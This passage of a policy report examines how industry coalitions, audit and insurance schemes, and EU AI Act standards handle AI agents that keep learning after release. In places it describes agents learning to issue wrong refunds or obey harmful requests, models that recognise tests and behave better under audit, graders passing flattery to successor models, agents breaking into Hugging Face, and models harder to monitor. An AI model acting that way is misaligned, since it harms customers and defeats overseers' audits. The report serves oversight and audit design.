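A developer can deal with some of these problems by limiting what the agent can do, whatever it learns. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent came to associate refunds with good ratings. If the payment system had refused any refund above $50 and stopped after $1,000 a day, the agent could still have learned the wrong lesson, but it could have refunded no more than $1,000 a day. The limits would have to sit in software that the agent can't rewrite. A plan could then allow new notes and tools but require a fresh assessment for any increase in the limits or any new access, for instance to customers'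 medical records.

This approach suits an agent with a defined job, because somebody can work out which permissions the job requires and how much harm they allow. It suits a general-purpose agent much less well. An agent that can read email, spend money and run code for any purpose already has enough access to cause serious harm, and would be much less useful without it. A change plan could specify how such an agent learns, when the developer tests it and what is off limits to it, but couldn't establish beforehand that the agent would behave acceptably after learning from unforeseen tasks.

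## Industry coalitions for frontier models and AI agents

Formal standards for AI agents that learn are still mostly proposals. Meanwhile, the companies that build, secure and insure agents have written their own documents, as have the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. MLCommons supplies benchmarks, while the five efforts below mainly cover how companies should manage, secure and audit their systems.

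| Body or standard | Who may take part | What its main text does | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Large developers that meet its criteria | Describes members' practice | Nobody |
| Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) | Anyone, for technical work | Shares security guidance | Nobody |
| Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) | Any organisation can seek a listing | Sets control objectives | Certifiers, at the higher level |
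| AIUC-1 | Companies with AI agents | Sets requirements | An auditor and the standard's owner |
| AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) | Nobody joins; it is a think tank | Proposes how audits should work | Nobody yet |

### The developers' own forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three conditions for membership. A company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record of safety, and intend to contribute. The board has six members, one from each company. The Forum's operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, which is small for an association of companies this size.

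Much of its work concerns frontier AI frameworks, in which a developer sets capability thresholds for its own models. One threshold might be the ability to give substantial help with making a biological weapon. The developer tests whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) explains how outsiders can help with both steps. They can rerun the developer's tests, review its reasoning, try their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The developer decides when to involve them and how deeply they look. *Third-Party Assessments* presents these as current and emerging practices "rather than prescribed standards", so members can't breach them. The annual report mentions no complaints against members and no procedure for hearing them.

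The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can carry out outside assessments and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. It also says that reviews of a developer's safety reasoning describe one point in time and may miss how a system evolves or degrades. Rerunning a test may require a nearly identical version of the model, so a developer that updates its model every week may have to keep old versions. For an agent, it may also have to keep the saved notes and tools. The Forum's report on outside assessment doesn't ask developers to keep any of these. Its separate report on capability assessments doesn't cover monitoring after release.

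### Security guidance and a register of controls

CoSAI, a project of the open standards consortium OASIS Open, is easier to join. Any developer can take part in its technical work without paying a fee, and sponsors fund the project. By its first anniversary it had more than 45 partner organisations, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025). Sponsors can also gain influence. Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, announced that it had become a sponsor and was taking a seat on the governing board.

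Since September 2025, CoSAI (2026) has published guidance on signing model files, responding to incidents, managing agents' identities and access rights, and dividing responsibility when AI goes wrong. It has also covered the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools.

Signing is the most relevant of these to model updates. A developer attaches a cryptographic signature to a model file, and a customer can later check that nobody has altered the file, so the customer would notice an unannounced retraining. But if an agent with fixed weights filled its memory with bad advice, the signature on the weights would stay valid. A signature on a new version also proves only who released it, so the customer would still need test results.

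CoSAI doesn't certify anyone, so it never has to decide whether a member is at fault. One of its workstreams is developing a checklist and scorecard that organisations can use to assess their own products.

CSA, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security, arranges for outside checks. Version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix, from June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 security domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls in its Annex A, though a longer list isn't necessarily stricter.

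The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) says that to reach Level 2 of its assurance programme, STAR for AI, an organisation must submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a validated questionnaire on CSA's controls. The questionnaire adds detail about controls but includes no test of the model, so a bank could reach Level 2 with untested versions of its fraud detector that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor had missed.

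Early uptake was slow. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA, 2025) named Microsoft and Zendesk as the first two organisations to reach Level 2, in November 2025. BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* reports that the third followed in late January. CSA's public register lists only organisations that succeeded, so it doesn't show how many tried and failed. In March 2026, CSA issued *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026), which sets conditions for certifiers that assess organisations against the matrix.

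### Testing agents every quarter, and insuring them

AIUC-1 is stricter on testing because it requires regular attacks on the agent itself. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that raised $15 million in 2025, owns the standard. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), AIUC-1 has about 50 requirements and is modeled partly on SOC 2, a common type of audit report on software companies' controls.

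The company seeking a certificate chooses an accredited auditor and has some say in what the audit covers. AIUC conducts the technical tests, which look for failures such as data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs. The auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the company conforms. BSI, the British standards body, is among those offering the certification. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) now lets companies on its register display the AIUC-1 mark, and cites quarterly red-teaming as one reason to trust it.

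Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to AINews' *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*. If the agent resisted 5,000 independent attacks, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate against attacks of that kind would be 0.06%. If the testers divided the attacks equally among ten kinds of failure, each kind would get 500 attacks and its limit would be 0.6%. Neither figure measures how often the agent fails with ordinary customers, most of whom aren't attacking it.

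Quarterly tests are a big improvement on an annual visit, but they are infrequent for an agent that learns every day. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time, the next test will come about six and a half weeks later on average. An agent that saves 50 notes a day accumulates about 4,500 between tests. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues studied went wrong within 100 simulated rounds, which a busy call centre might complete in a morning. A developer could also replace the underlying model the day after a test and wait almost three months for the next one, unless the change triggered an earlier test.

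Even a well-timed test could miss the problem if AIUC tested a fresh copy of the agent that lacked the notes and tools the deployed agent had saved.

AIUC connects certification to insurance. In February 2026 it issued a policy to ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices. The policy, backed by established insurers, covers financial loss from data leaks and from false statements by its AI agent. AIUC argues that insurers have improved safety before, citing fire insurance, the testing of electrical appliances, and crash tests for cars (Fortune, 2025). Insurers have a reason to want honest tests because they pay when an insured product fails.

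AIUC's incentives are more mixed. It writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible, so it earns more when more agents pass, while the established insurers presumably bear at least part of the losses. Auditors compete for repeat business from the companies they examine, and a strict one may lose clients. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the result as "credible, independent evidence", but the tests are independent only of the agent's developer, not of the company selling the policy.

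An insurer also loses no more than the policy limit, so with a $10 million limit, it loses as much from a $10 million accident as from a $1 billion one. It therefore has good reason to reduce wrong refunds and leaked records, but much less reason to pay for tests of rare disasters. A claims record showing that certified agents caused fewer losses than similar uncertified ones would be strong evidence for AIUC's approach, but the first policy is less than a year old, so such a record will take time to build.

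### Audits of the whole company

AVERI wants outside auditors to examine frontier developers much more deeply than they do now. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. The Decoder reports that it had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. AVERI accepts free model access from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank and not exactly an auditor, although it plans some pilot audits.

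Its main proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. It recommends AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

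Deception is a serious concern because a developer could show auditors a safer model than the one it uses. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly during emissions tests. A model that recognises tests could cause the same problem even if its developer is honest.

Brundage and colleagues disagree with the Frontier Model Forum about how much access auditors should have. The Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need and protecting training data and model weights. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access, which can include model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, and interviews with staff. The Forum has a real security argument, since every outsider with access is another possible route for theft. Brundage and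 colleagues answer that companies already share secrets with financial auditors under strict conditions, and that a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. That seems workable for documents, but testing a model's internals is harder to do under such restrictions.

Their proposal is more demanding on updates than any document described here from the other four bodies. An audit should state the assumptions behind its conclusions, and those conclusions should lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, hold extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and use software to monitor fast-changing parts continuously.

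The wording of an audit finding's assumptions affects how long the finding applies to a learning agent. A finding that assumes the agent's memory stays the same lapses when the agent saves its first note. If the finding assumes only that the developer hasn't changed the weights, it could still apply after the kind of learning that made Shao and colleagues' coding agent comply with harmful requests. A better assumption would be one that software can monitor and that remains meaningful as the agent learns. For the customer-service agent, the auditor might assume that the payment system still refuses any refund above $50.

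None of this is binding yet, so no developer can have failed an AVERI audit. The proposal's arguments may be right, but some of its co-authors would gain from more auditing and insurance. They include people from METR and Apollo Research, which assess frontier models, and from AIUC, which is also an AVERI donor according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. The proposal also recommends that governments require explicit insurance for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers.

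### Memory, tools and successors

The coalitions address agents that learn through memory mostly incidentally. CoSAI's guidance on access rights can limit the harm an agent does, regardless of what it has learned. AIUC-1's tests can detect unwanted learned behaviour if the testers include the agent's memory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists a brief on security practices for AI agents, dated June 2026, and another on agents and biological tools. No title up to the end of July mentions memory or continuous learning. The AVERI proposal comes closest to a rule for such agents, because it treats changes in the software around a model as a reason to doubt an earlier finding.

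AI systems that help develop their successors get more attention, though mainly as a dangerous capability. Forum members test whether a model could carry out AI research on its own. These tests provide a useful warning, but a model can pass on its faults long before it can do such research. For example, if a developer uses its current model to grade training examples for the next one, and the model gives slightly better grades to answers that flatter the user, the successor may learn to flatter. This could happen even if neither model could run a research project unaided, so a capability test wouldn't detect it.

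Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors consider models a company uses only internally and have access to training processes. An auditor could then ask which model graded the examples, check a sample of the grades against human judgements, and compare the old and new models on flattery. The paper's scope permits these steps but doesn't prescribe them. OpenAI has separately asked the US government to lead work on global standards for AI systems that improve themselves, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

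### The argument over self-regulation

Three of the largest developers went beyond sharing practice in September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a new standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. According to Stan, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has announced what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

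The companies modeled the authority on FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, but it would have less power. FINRA can fine firms and bar people from the industry because federal law requires most brokerage firms to belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but dropped the idea after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Without a law behind the authority, a company it expelled could keep selling its models.

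Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. They promised internal controls, independent audits and a board committee to review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In November, several developers signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms, though the French group CeSIA said the pledge lacked effective enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). In December, several developers agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles in Britain (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

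Speed is a good argument for coalitions, with some qualifications. The Frontier Model Forum published four technical reports between April and August 2025, while an ISO standard takes about three years. But the Forum's reports contain no requirements, which makes agreement much easier to reach. CSA is a fairer example. It launched STAR for AI in October 2025 and recognised the first Level 2 organisations a month later. It could move this quickly largely because ISO/IEC 42001 and its certifiers already existed.

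Access to expertise is probably the better argument for industry coalitions. In March 2025, Forum members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, some of which they could not safely publish. They and several charitable donors also created a $12 million research fund. One of its grants paid for a test of 322 questions on practical virology, which safety teams and regulators outside the Forum can now use. A national standards committee would have struggled to produce either. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) also considers the White House agreement a positive step in many ways, but argues that it leaves questions open.

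Critics reply that companies with a commercial interest in the answer shouldn't decide what level of safety is sufficient. Steele (2026), in an article for the Roosevelt Institute, draws on the history of finance to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Companies might also use common standards against competitors. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of the plans for the new authority, reports that some people in the industry fear the authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. The account also reports that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the earlier plan for a body with government involvement.

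Researchers scored companies on public evidence that they had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House from 2023. The six members of the Forum scored highest, each with at least 60%. This doesn't show that membership made them more careful, since the Forum admits only companies with a record of safety work. The average score across all companies for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and Meta, a Forum member, scored zero. Meta may have had protections that it didn't disclose, but nobody had the authority to check.

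In a more recent case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code, during a security test in 2026. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. OpenAI was a founding member of the Forum, but membership gave no outsider the right to inspect or delay its testing. The formal challenge Duball describes is a class action in a California court.

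Coalitions are better placed to write test methods than to decide whether their members have passed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that the success of a FINRA-style body for AI will depend on its design. For the planned authority, the most important choices are whether people from outside the industry hold a majority on its board, whether its auditors can test a model without the developer's permission, and whether it must publish what they find.

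## Harmonised standards and the EU AI Act

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. No industry coalition can oblige a regulator to accept its documents as proof in this way. By October 2026 the Commission had cited one standard for the AI Act, which concerns how a provider manages its work rather than how well its AI system performs.

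### From a request to a presumption

Since 1985 the EU has put only "essential requirements" into many of its product laws and left the technical detail to standards. The process starts with a formal request, which for AI the European Commission sent to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced in June 2025 to match the final text. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for the standards: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management (including monitoring after release) and conformity assessment.

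JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. European Commission officials attend its meetings and explain the law, but they don't vote or write the text. In February 2026, the Commission reported that seven officials had registered as observers, in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Five came from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. CEN and CENELEC must also report to the Commission every six months.

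CEN and CENELEC publish the standard after the public enquiry and any final vote, but publication alone gives it no special legal effect. The Commission first compares it with the Act and the request, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The text should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and two people who run the same test should get the same result. In February 2025 about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

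If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. An annex shows which clauses correspond to which articles of the Act, and the presumption of conformity applies only where they correspond. The FAQ describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts a provider's compliance has to disprove it. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

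Suppose an authority investigates the triage supplier after the high-risk duties take effect. If the supplier's quality management follows a cited standard, the authority has to show where that management falls short. But if no cited standard covers accuracy, the supplier has to explain why a sensitivity of 92% is appropriate.

### What a provider does without one

A provider without a cited standard has the same legal duties but must work out for itself how to meet them. Annex IV of the Act requires the provider to describe its solutions in detail in the technical documentation and to list any other standards and specifications it applied.

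ETSI's specification for continuous auditing does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. ETSI is a recognised European standards organisation, but the Commission sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC. A supplier of an AI triage system could use ETSI's method and submit a year of weekly results as evidence. An authority might find the results persuasive, but would not have to presume conformity from them. The same is true of ETSI's security standard, EN 304 223, and the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001. Both have "EN" in their names, but a standard gives the presumption only if its reference is cited in the Official Journal of the European Union.

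For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, providers assess their own systems whether or not a standard exists. The lack of standards affects providers of biometric systems more, because they are the exception: Article 43(1) lets them avoid an outside assessor only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications.

Common specifications are requirements that the Commission writes itself when the standards bodies don't produce the standards it asked for, and they carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to write any for AI, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In the meantime it might issue guidance, which would help providers but carry no presumption of conformity.

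### The missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline set in the first request. They also missed the August deadline in the June 2025 version, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Individual drafts were delayed for longer. The listing for CEN's cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, gives August 2025 as the due date for submission to public enquiry, but CEN submitted the draft in May 2026. The logging draft reached public enquiry more than 15 months late.

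EU legislators responded by postponing the duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, cites the missing standards as one reason for the delay. The deadline for high-risk systems in the Act's listed uses, such as emergency triage, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws moved back a year, to 2 August 2028.

The new dates leave little slack. According to CEN's *prEN 18286* (2026), the public enquiry on the standard that the Commission has since cited opened on 30 October 2025. The citation came eleven and a half months later. CEN's listing for the logging draft, *prEN 18229-1*, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, which is already later than the mid-May citation that the same pace would imply. If the Commission then took eleven weeks to assess the logging standard, as it did with the earlier one, providers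 would have about three and a half months between its citation and the start of the first duties. Drafts that reached public enquiry later would leave even less time.

Postponement also affects systems already in use, because Article 111(2) of the Act exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.) Under Recital 177, such a change is equivalent to a substantial modification, which depends partly on what the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment. A system released before the duties applied may never have had that assessment, so it is unclear how much weekly retraining it could undergo before losing the exemption. New weights alone probably wouldn't end the exemption, but adding a new kind of input might.

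### EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard in July. EN 18286 sets quality management system requirements for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

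European committees prefer to adopt international standards where they can. The Commission considered an existing one, ISO/IEC 42001, for Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management, but concluded that it was unsuitable because of "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the triage supplier considers consequences for itself as well as for patients and society, so the hospital cancelling its contract is a risk to manage. The Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which includes a missed patient but not a lost contract. The two also differ in purpose, since ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation meet objectives it has largely chosen, while a quality management system under Article 17 is meant to ensure that the provider complies with the Act.

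In a presentation for companies, BSI (2026) compared Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management:

| What Article 17 requires | In ISO 9001 | In ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the law, including conformity assessment | Nothing | Nothing |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | General rules on making products | Rules for processes; the organisation selects its controls |
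| Systems and procedures for managing data | Nothing | Controls that the organisation selects |
| Monitoring after release under Article 72 | Nothing | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |

BSI sells certification and training, so it benefits when companies believe their existing certificate isn't enough. It is still right on these points, though "nothing" slightly understates what ISO 9001 covers, since that standard has general rules on documented information. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could reuse much of its work on data, internal audits and management review. It would still have to add a strategy for legal compliance and a monitoring system for each high-risk product.

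Article 17 requires providers to have procedures for managing modifications to the system and for testing it before, during and after development, at a stated frequency. These two requirements matter particularly for systems that learn. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the triage supplier could leave out a testing control if it justified the omission. Under Article 17, a small provider can meet the requirements in a simpler way, but it must still meet them.

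Article 17 does not set the frequency, so the supplier could still write "every fourth version" into its procedures, and an authority would have to challenge that choice under the articles on risk or accuracy. EN 18286 does not protect the supplier against such a challenge.

A claimant might also dispute in court whether the presumption of conformity covers quality management. A recital in the European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, and quality management is in Article 17. The Commission has still cited EN 18286, the quality management standard, and its officials are unlikely to dispute the effect.

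Providers don't need a certificate to benefit from the presumption of conformity, since it depends on whether they meet the standard, regardless of who checked. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, supports the standard. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC contributed from the beginning and expects stronger safeguards against unsafe or misleading AI.

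### The drafts still to come

By July 2026, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. The table below matches the main documents to the Act by subject. The data sheet listed those marked "July 2026" in the table as under development.

| Article of the Act | Document | Latest position found |
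|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | prEN 18228 | German public enquiry closed 11 November 2026 |
| 10, data | prEN 18284 on datasets; prEN 18283 on bias | Under development, July 2026 |
| 12, logging | prEN 18229-1 | Submitted to enquiry 28 May 2026 |
| 13, transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Under development, July 2026 |
| 14, human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Under development, July 2026 |
| 15, accuracy | prEN 18281 on computer vision | Under development, July 2026 |
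| 15, cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Submitted to enquiry 7 May 2026 |
| 17, quality management | EN 18286 | Cited 14 October 2026 |
| 43, conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Under development, July 2026 |

Robustness is missing from the table, although the Commission asked for specifications on it and Article 15(4), which includes the duty on feedback loops, covers it. None of the 17 European drafts named on the Luxembourg sheet has the word in its title. One of the other 18 may cover it, or the committee may adopt an international text. For a provider whose model retrains on its own results, a robustness standard is the most important one to watch for.

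JTC 21 is also preparing a guide to how these documents relate to each other. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the guide as purely informative, with no requirements and no presumption of conformity with the Act.

The harmonised standards are unlikely to define how safe a system must be. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the risk management draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The triage supplier would still have to justify its 92%, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001 and ETSI's specification.

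A text that lets similar providers choose very different limits arguably leaves room for arbitrary choices, so it fits poorly with the Commission's checklist. Leaving the limits to providers also means that a presumption of conformity with Article 9 would mostly cover their methods. Numerical limits would have to come from sector-specific standards, authorities or courts.

### What the drafts ask of a system that learns

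Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and use it to evaluate whether the system still complies. The recital on this duty, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that providers should, where relevant, analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. If the hospital bought a second model to schedule its nurses, and that model assigned fewer nurses to patients classed as non-urgent, an urgent patient misclassified by the triage model would wait longer. Neither supplier would find this by monitoring only its own product.

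Three documents deal with monitoring after release. EN 18286 covers the organisation's procedures. The risk management draft has a clause on activities before and after a product goes on sale. The logging draft is the most specific because it sets out what the system itself must be able to record.

Under the logging draft, an AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification and support monitoring after release. Each purpose has its own clause on which events to log, and the provider must keep reassessing the list. Events can include changes in prediction accuracy, data quality and the state of the system. That wording is broad enough to cover an agent that saves a note or writes a tool while its weights stay fixed.

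An event can also be something expected that didn't happen. Suppose the triage supplier releases three of its 52 yearly versions without the usual test. A log that records only completed tests would show just 49 successes. A log designed around this definition could record the three missing tests as events, so an auditor wouldn't have to sample the right weeks to find them.

The draft requires the provider to keep logs long enough for someone to identify irreversible harm and trace its cause. By the time doctors confirm that the model missed a patient, the provider may have replaced the version responsible. The logs therefore have to show which version assessed each patient, and the provider would also need to keep the old versions to rerun the case.

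The draft's definition of traceability is harder to apply to learning systems. Under it, logs should let an authority or provider verify that the system operated "in conformity with the version placed on the market". On a strict reading, a triage model that retrains every week would fail after seven days because it would no longer match the version that first went on sale. It would be more sensible to treat a new version as conforming if it stays within the changes that the provider described in its initial assessment, as Article 43(4) allows. The final text would be clearer if it included this rule, and logs would then need to record the limits on those changes as well as the version number.

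Some organisations that use high-risk systems, probably including a public hospital, must themselves assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start, and update the assessment if relevant elements change. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting on a template until 15 January 2027 and that the duty applies from December 2027. To know when to update the assessment, the hospital would need the supplier to tell it about changes, including how each new version performs for particular groups of patients.

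### General-purpose models and their Code of Practice

Unlike the triage supplier, providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have had duties under the Act since August 2025 but have no harmonised standards on the way. The Act allows such standards for these models, but the Commission had not requested any as of October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

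The Commission points instead to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that it has endorsed. It presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard, though it acknowledges in its FAQ that the presumption of conformity is "unique to harmonised standards". A company that signs the Code can use it to show how it complies, but the Commission can decide that the company has broken the law without first overturning a presumption. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

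The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, and deals with updates more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Under the July 2025 text, a provider writes a Model Report explaining to the AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must revise the report if it has reason to think that something, such as further training or access to new tools, has materially undermined that explanation. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish reassessing the risks before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

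These rules name triggers and set a maximum interval, which most of the documents for other AI systems do not do. They still depend on the word "materially", so a developer that changed its model slightly every week could judge each change immaterial and make about 26 such changes before the six-month update. The Code also concerns the model and its provider. When a customer builds an agent on the model and lets the agent save notes, the provider may never learn what the notes contain, and the agent can become less safe without any change that the provider would have to report.

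The Code also requires outside evaluation, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the provider has searched for a qualified independent evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception depends on who counts as qualified. At a workshop in July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, says that evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants asked for clearer criteria on managerial and financial influence.

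It is hard for evaluators to be financially independent because a provider normally pays for its own evaluation. If one provider supplied 60% of an evaluator's income, the evaluator would have a reason to avoid a harsh finding. But a strict limit on income from one provider could disqualify much of a small field, and providers could then use the exception for those who can't find an evaluator. A limit that tightened as the field grew would reduce this problem.

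The Code requires providers to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses these duties and provides a checklist. Providers must also give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. If a model is updated often, computing power could be the scarcest of these, because the monitoring team may be competing for it with the team that trains the next version.

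Enforcement has begun with questions to providers. Uuk cites a report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to develop the ability to check these claims, including evaluation results and the amount of computing power used, and to use fines and removal from the market if necessary. Harmonised standards wouldn't resolve this criticism, because a standard can specify how to run a test, but somebody still has to check whether the provider ran it on the model it sells.

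### The dispute over who writes the standards

The longest-running complaint about the AI standards is that companies with an interest in the rules help to write them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, made this complaint in *Bias baked in* (2025) and took it to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting, and it wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests.

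The group based its legal argument on a 2016 ruling, *James Elliott Construction*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The group argued that the people who write them should therefore work as openly as other lawmakers. The European Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and check the result. But it maintained that private organisations are responsible for the drafting and that it has no power to dictate their technical choices.

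The makeup of JTC 21's membership is hard to establish because the Commission holds no official statistics and the committee's member list shows only which national body appointed each expert. The committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire in March 2025. Based on the results, the Commission says that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

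This is weaker evidence against industry dominance than it looks, because the Commission's reply gives no response rate and outsiders can't open the platform that holds the results. The "independents" category is also vague, since a self-employed consultant may work mostly for AI companies. In an invented example, civil society, authorities and academics make up 40% of the experts, independents 12% and industry the other 48%. The first four groups together have a majority, but if all the independents have industry clients, 60% of the experts have ties to industry. The demand that consultants disclose their clients therefore matters more than the headcount.

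The number of experts is an imperfect measure of influence, because national bodies cast the votes and a company that pays someone to attend every meeting will usually shape a text more than a volunteer who attends one in five. Organisations outside industry also hold some important posts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group.

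The EU pays for part of this participation. Its average yearly grants are €1.37 million for ANEC, €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the trade unions. These sums cover all their work on standards, not only AI. The Commission found in its own evaluation that the length of the process and the cost of taking part still hold such groups back.

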